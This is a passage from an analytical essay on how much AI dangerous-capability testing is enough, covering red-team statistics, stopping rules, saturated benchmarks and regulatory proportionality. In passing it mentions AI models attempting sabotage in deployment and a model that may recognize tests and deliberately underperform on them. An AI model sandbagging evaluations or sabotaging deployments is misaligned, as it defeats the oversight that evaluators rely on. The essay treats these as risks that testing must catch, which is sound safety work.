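| OpenAI, biology | Scores against indicative thresholds, with the required number unclear | Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |

### The case for judgment and the case against it

Tests differ in quality, and a simple count of results ignores this. Anthropic's DNA screening test can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functional virus, so it should count for less than a test backed by laboratory measurements. The thresholds also concern real-world effects, such as whether a team could do without a leading specialist, which no score measures directly.

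In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), David Duvenaud recalls a team at Anthropic trying to write a formula that defined danger as a certain level of hacking plus certain levels of planning and social engineering. Combining them "became really a big mess", and the team felt it couldn't defend the result. It turned to more realistic tests of sabotage and worked backwards from a whole deployment to the threshold for a single interaction.

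That approach makes the rule clearer, but it can require a huge number of tests. Suppose a model will have 100,000 opportunities for sabotage in a year, and the company accepts a 10% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, each can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take nearly three million tests with no successes. A company has to extrapolate from far fewer tests, which again requires judgment.

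When the verdict rests on judgment, outsiders can't tell in advance what would change it, and the people judging usually work for a company that wants to release the model. Even honest judges can easily examine an alarming result more closely than a reassuring one.

In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, for example, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and measured performance against simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but the second would apply to any high score, because the test was designed to use simulated people. If that reason is enough to set a high score aside, no score on this test would count as evidence of danger, although a low score could still count as reassurance.

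Judgments about weaknesses can have a similar bias. Anthropic's red teamers generally used an early version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic updated its thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons before its August risk report. Such changes may be justified, but they make it harder to compare a new verdict with an old one.

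Judgment has also made companies more careful. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than weaker models have, without declaring that it had crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement. He doubted that GPT-6.2 deserved a Critical rating for biology but was not confident, partly because he worried that the model recognized tests and might underperform on them.

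In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also from November 2026, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the company's higher biology threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Reviewers are especially likely to miss one if they judge a new model by the last model's weaknesses. They will check for those weaknesses again, but a new ability may make some of them irrelevant. For instance, a model that tests thousands of candidate designs may not need good ideas of its own.

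### What to write down before running the test

A company can keep judgment and still commit itself beforehand. It needs to record the current verdict, the result that would change it, and what the company would then do. Suppose a team adds a simulated laboratory as its ninth test and plans ten runs:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Two or more complete workflows | Treat the model as over the threshold |
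| One complete workflow | Run 20 more, and treat any further success as over the threshold |
| None | Leave the verdict as it is |
| Refusals or a broken environment | Repair the cause and run the test again |

Assuming independent runs, this rule would judge a model that completes the workflow in 20% of runs to be over the threshold 89% of the time. If grading errors give a harmless model a false success in 1% of runs, that model would be judged over the threshold about 2% of the time. Acting on a single success in the first ten runs would also detect the dangerous model 89% of the time, but would raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 10%.

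The team should also list the reasons it would accept for discounting a high score. If it would dismiss any success because the laboratory is only simulated, it should find this out before paying for the test. Reasons that come up later may still be good, but someone outside the team should review any that lead to a more lenient verdict. The company can raise its safeguards on judgment alone.

The record should also cover the rest of the suite. If the existing eight tests already put the model over the threshold, a ninth can't change the verdict unless the company would let a low score reverse it. If four disqualifying weaknesses keep the model below the threshold, the team has to decide whether success in the simulated laboratory would outweigh them.

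If no result from a test would change the verdict, the test doesn't improve detection, though it may have other uses. SecureBio's finding about refusals led OpenAI to change the model's safeguards but not its capability rating, and an exploratory test can help a team choose a sensible threshold for the next model.

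## Spending the next unit of effort and deciding when to stop

A test that could change the verdict still uses money, computing and expert time that could go to other work. A team with a fixed budget can run its existing tests more often, strengthen elicitation, build a new test, or replace an old test with a new one. It can compare these options by the marginal detection each provides.

Suppose half of the total weight belongs to hazards that the suite tests well, 30% to abilities that only long tasks reveal, and 20% to hazards that no test requires. The table shows invented miss rates for four options with the same initial cost:

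| Option | Well tested | Long tasks | Untested | Overall miss rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current suite | 10% | 60% | 100% | 43% | |
| More trials | 5% | 50% | 100% | 37.5% | 5.5 points |
| Stronger elicitation | 5% | 20% | 100% | 28.5% | 14.5 points |
| New test | 10% | 60% | 40% | 31% | 12 points |
| New test in place of an old one | 12% | 60% | 40% | 32% | 11 points |

Stronger elicitation gains more here, but if the weights of the last two classes were swapped, the new test would gain 18 points and elicitation 10.5. Replacing an old test lowers detection by one point but avoids having to run that test on every later model.

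The team should recalculate after each unit of effort. Once elicitation has cut the miss rate on long tasks to 20%, further work on those tasks can gain at most six points, while the new test would still gain 12.

### How much a clean result can show

Running more trials is usually the easiest option. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the value of extra trials when testers send a model adversarial prompts and none produces a harmful output. The same arithmetic applies to capability tests, with successes at a dangerous task in place of harmful outputs.

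If each prompt independently produces harm with probability p, the chance of a clean result on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or half that, and testers use 520 prompts, the size of a common public set called AdvBench:

likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.001)⁵²⁰ / (1 − 0.0005)⁵²⁰ = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would provide no evidence. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the clean result lowers the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. Even the riskier model would produce an average of only about 0.5 harmful outputs per 520 prompts, so seeing none is unsurprising.

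The value of a clean result depends heavily on how common the harm is:

| Higher harm rate (the lower is half of it) | Chance of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 46,049 |

For a harm rate around 1%, 520 prompts are therefore plenty. One harmful output among them would still be evidence that the model is the safer one, because the riskier one should have produced about five. For rare harms, finding no harmful outputs mainly gives an upper limit on the rate. With none in 520 prompts, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.57%.

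A procedure that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply needs far fewer trials. Kaur considers a campaign in which testers adapt each attempt to the model's earlier answers. If the campaign succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and lowers a 50% chance of danger to 10%. The same reduction would take about 4,400 of the prompts in the first example.

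The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign. A campaign that only tried more prompts of the same kind couldn't reach both. If it succeeded 90% of the time against a model with a 0.1% harm rate, it would succeed about 68% of the time against a model with half that rate. The testers would need something that distinguishes the two models better than the original prompts do.

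A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough either. If a campaign succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the sharper campaign. To estimate both rates, a team needs some models known to have the hazard and some known to lack it, which is another use for planted capabilities. According to Kaur, laboratories often build models with a known ability but almost never report how often their procedure reveals it.

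All these figures assume that trials are approximately independent. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat those prompts alike. If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of tests would be about 274, and the likelihood ratio would be roughly 0.87 instead of 0.77. This is an approximation, but this kind of dependence makes a clean result weaker evidence.

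An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowing what the first person learned.

Testers can also repeat the same prompt many times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores after a few answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates after many. Repetition is useful when an attacker could try again, but it doesn't help if the test can't detect the hazard at all.

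### Where to aim a new test

If a team decides to build a new test, it has to choose how difficult to make it. The model by Bova and colleagues, which gives a suite a sensitivity at each level of a single scale of danger, can help with this. It assumes that a test always fails if it requires more ability than the AI model has. The chance of missing a model that has crossed the threshold is then:

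miss probability = exp(−R)

R is the suite's sensitivity added up over every level between the threshold and the model's true level. A sensitivity of 0.5 over one unit of the scale adds 0.5 to R. The formula multiplies the miss probabilities for very small steps along the scale.

In this example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The suite's sensitivity is 0.5 per unit up to level 6 and 0.1 per unit above it, perhaps because nobody has had time to build the harder tests. For a model at level 10, R is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, so the suite misses the crossing 41% of the time.

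| Change to the suite | Miss probability, model at level 7 | Miss probability, model at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 41% |
| Double the sensitivity below level 5 | 55% | 41% |
| Add 0.5 between levels 5 and 6 | 33% | 25% |
| Spread 0.5 evenly between levels 6 and 10 | 48% | 25% |

Tests below the threshold add nothing, however many the team builds, because models on either side of the threshold would be expected to pass them. Tests just above the threshold do best in this table, since every model well past the threshold can pass them. Returns also diminish. A second increase of 0.5 between levels 5 and 6 would lower the miss probability for the level 10 model from 25% to 15%, a smaller reduction than the first increase gave.

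Bova and colleagues warn against devoting all testing to detecting whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because testing has other purposes too. If the threshold is far above current models, a team that tests only there gets no warning as models approach it and may not have safeguards ready. If the team tests only around the current level, a sudden jump in ability can take a model beyond all its tests. They recommend balancing tests near the estimated frontier with tests of more severe dangers. They also point out that a team that starts late has to invest more in less time and knows less about how fast abilities are growing.

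The single scale is the weakest part of the model. Suppose a suite has an R of 3 above the threshold, which implies a miss probability of 5%. If 2.5 of that comes from biology tests and 0.5 from cyber tests, the suite would have a 61% chance of missing an AI model that is dangerous only in cyber. The ordering can also fail within one field. A specialized model might design a protein that few experts could, yet fail an easier troubleshooting question.

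A team can reduce the problem by calculating R separately for each hazard. The sensitivities are still hard to estimate, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The formula is therefore more useful for finding parts of the scale with no tests than for calculating a miss rate to report.

### Estimating what the next probe will find

Open-ended exploration has no fixed list of questions, so a team needs some other sign that it is running out of things to find. One such sign is the Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed.

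Suppose 200 comparable probes reveal 12 distinct hazards, and three of those hazards appeared only once. The estimate is:

chance that the next probe reveals a new hazard = hazards seen exactly once / number of probes = 3/200 = 1.5%

The reason is that three of the 200 probes each found a hazard that no other probe found, so a probe picked at random has a 3 in 200 chance of having revealed something the other 199 missed. At that rate, the team should expect to run about 67 more probes before finding a thirteenth hazard. If each probe costs $200 of expert time, the next discovery should cost about $13,000, which the team can compare with the cost of a new method.

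Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen only once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
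| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Without the estimate, an engineer might have made the wrong choice at both points. At 12 hours, the most recent discovery was 18 minutes old, which suggested that the search was nearly over. At 24 hours, it was 31 seconds old, which suggested that the search was far from over. But another six days of fuzzing raised the share of paths found by only about two percentage points, and the program never crashed.

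With 200 probes instead of 100 million, the estimate is very uncertain. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, which adapts the method to language models, uses a smoothed version because the original varies so much between samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that, with N probes and 95% confidence, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N) of the truth. For 200 probes that is 36 percentage points, and narrowing it to one point would take about 257,000 probes. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the usual error is much smaller, but an estimate based on three hazards could easily have been half or twice as large. If no hazard had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but that would not mean the true value was zero.

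The probes also have to be comparable and independent. One long probe might reveal several hazards together, and the simple formula would count each of them. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the probes that revealed at least one hazard found only once. If one probe had found all three rare hazards, this estimate would be 1/200, or 0.5%. In the paper's fuzzing experiments, a tester who relied on the simple formula would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

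Learning causes the opposite error. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that use earlier results to choose later inputs, which raises the chance of finding a particular bug over time. Human testers also improve with practice, so their early probes may understate what the next one could find.

A shared blind spot is more serious because no amount of data corrects it. If all 200 probes ask for written answers, a hazard that appears only when the model operates laboratory equipment will never show up. The estimate would be 1.5% whether there were ten such hazards or none. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about code that a fuzzer can't reach.

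A low estimate is therefore a reason to change methods rather than stop testing. The estimate also treats all hazards alike, although the rarest could be the worst. A rate that is low for testers may also be high once the public has the model.

### Dropping tests to pay for new ones

A team can free some of its budget by dropping tests that seem redundant, which software engineers call test-suite reduction. They usually remove tests as long as the rest still cover the same code. Wong and colleagues (1998) found little or no loss of detection when they shrank test sets while keeping coverage constant, but other early experiments, on suites of various sizes, found that reduction could severely damage detection.

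Those studies used planted faults, but Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) used real failures in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*. They reduced the test suites of 32 Java projects as they stood at various points in the past, then checked whether the reduced suites would have caught the faults behind 1,478 later failed builds. A build is an attempt to assemble and test a new version of a program.

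In one project, reduction removed 419 of 753 tests. A later build failed one test, which was among the 419, so the reduced suite would have missed the fault. Another build failed nine tests, of which the reduced suite kept one. All nine failures had the same cause, so the remaining test would have been enough to detect it.

Shi and colleagues couldn't inspect every failure by hand, so they calculated the loss under several assumptions. Under the most pessimistic, that every failing test reveals a different fault, reduced suites missed at least one fault in up to 52.2% of failed builds. That figure probably overstates the usual loss. But the standard measures, such as how many tests the reduction removed, predicted the loss poorly, and a suite's past losses predicted it only somewhat better. Shi and colleagues concluded that their results confirmed earlier concerns from Rothermel and colleagues,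 among others.

They also found that a suite about a fifth of the original size would have caught every later fault that the full suite caught. But the developers couldn't have known in advance which tests to keep, because later changes to a program bring new faults.

AI evaluators face the same problem with each new model when they decide which evaluations to keep. Chen and colleagues found that reduced test suites lose less detection when they preserve the planted faults caught rather than coverage, which suggests that choosing evaluations the same way would be safer. Running a seemingly redundant evaluation less often is safer still than dropping it. A team could skip it for minor updates but bring it back after a surprising result elsewhere in the suite.

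### When to replace a saturated test

Evaluators often want to drop saturated tests, on which current models score near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes two causes of saturation. Models may have made real progress and mastered the task, or the test may no longer detect differences that still exist between them.

For example, a team that tested cyber ability only with the Cybench benchmark would have missed a large increase between Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the Opus 4.6 system card, reports that Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench when it had 30 attempts per task. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the company could no longer use current benchmarks "to track capability progression". Mythos Preview also scored 100% on Cybench. But on a newer test of attacking the Firefox browser,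 it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

How useful a saturated test is depends on the result. Suppose models above a threshold pass it 98% of the time and models just below pass it 95% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, so it is almost no evidence that the model is above the threshold. A failure has a ratio of 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, which is moderate evidence that the model is below it.

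A saturated test is worth keeping if it takes little effort to run and the team also tests weaker models, some of which may fail it. It can also reveal faulty testing. If a strong new model fails tasks that earlier models passed easily, the likely explanations include refusals, a broken environment and deliberate underperformance. A team might keep a small sample of the old questions for this purpose.

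When the team needs to distinguish between models that all pass, it should replace the test. Before retiring the old one, it should run both versions on several models so that it doesn't mistake a change in scores for a change in ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that larger test sets were less likely to saturate, and recommends refreshing questions and rotating hidden ones. But adding questions of the same difficulty to a test that models have mastered would not help. The Firefox test was informative because it was harder.

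### Weighing burden against effectiveness

Companies are not the only ones deciding how much testing is enough, because regulators can require evaluations too. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply a principle of EU law to this decision. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They set three conditions for requiring an evaluation:

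- **Suitable.** It provides enough information about the risk, which depends on how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous it is.
- **Necessary.** No other evaluation is at least as effective with a lower burden.
- **Balanced.** Its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

Burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. On a plot of effectiveness against burden, the evaluations that meet the second condition form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Any evaluation off the curve imposes more burden than necessary for what it reveals. Meeting the third condition means choosing a point on the curve.

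Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap. It shows the model which code contains the flaw, so failure is informative but success is only a weak warning. BountyBench is closer to the work of real security experts but requires several connected systems. CyberGym has the most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Each has versions on the frontier, so a regulator could start with the cheapest and require the others only if the results suggest a higher risk. These tests can quickly fall off the frontier as models saturate them. On CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored about 66% and Mythos Preview 83%.

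Running a cheap test first saves money but can miss more dangerous models, because only the models it flags get the expensive test. Suppose the cheap test misses 10% of dangerous models and the expensive one misses 20%. If the misses are independent, using the tests in sequence misses 28%, compared with 20% for the expensive test alone. Suppose also that the cheap test costs 1 unit per model and the expensive one costs 20. If the cheap test flags six of 20 models, the sequence costs 140 units, compared with 400 for running the expensive test on all of them. That may be a good trade for low-risk models. For the most capable ones, the team should use a very low threshold for further testing, or skip the cheap test and go straight to the expensive one.

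A bigger problem is that the proposal compares evaluations one at a time. A test that is weaker and more expensive than another would fail the second condition even if, like test B in the earlier example with ten hazards, it were the only one to reveal some hazards. Such a test could pass if the regulator measured effectiveness by marginal detection, given the tests a company already runs. Mougan and colleagues recognize that effectiveness has several dimensions that no single score captures, so their framework leaves room for this change.

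### Two different reasons to stop

A team can stop because it has enough evidence, or because more evidence would cost more than it is worth.

Kaur gives a rule for when a company has enough evidence to release a model. If releasing a dangerous model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company should release only when the odds of danger are below 1 to L. Suppose L is 100 and the odds start out even. Each failure of the campaign with rates of 90% and 10% divides the odds by nine, so two failures bring them to 1 to 81, which is still too high, and a third brings them to 1 to 729, which is low enough. With prompts that separate harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the company would need 9,204 clean results.

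The other reason to stop is that the best remaining test isn't worth its cost. Suppose the test costs $50,000 and would raise detection by one percentage point, and the model has a 20% chance of having a hazard. The chance that the test reveals a hazard the suite would otherwise miss is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%, so it is worth buying if catching the hazard would prevent more than $25 million of harm. A pandemic could easily cause more harm than that, so a team working on hazards that could cause one will more often stop because it has no useful tests left than because the remaining tests aren't worth their cost.

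A company can reach this point without enough evidence to release the model. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, and calculates that if both are below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts couldn't halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. More prompts would waste money, but the clean results wouldn't show that the model is safe. The company should then look for another kind of evidence, such as a laboratory trial, or apply the safeguards it would use if the model had crossed the threshold.
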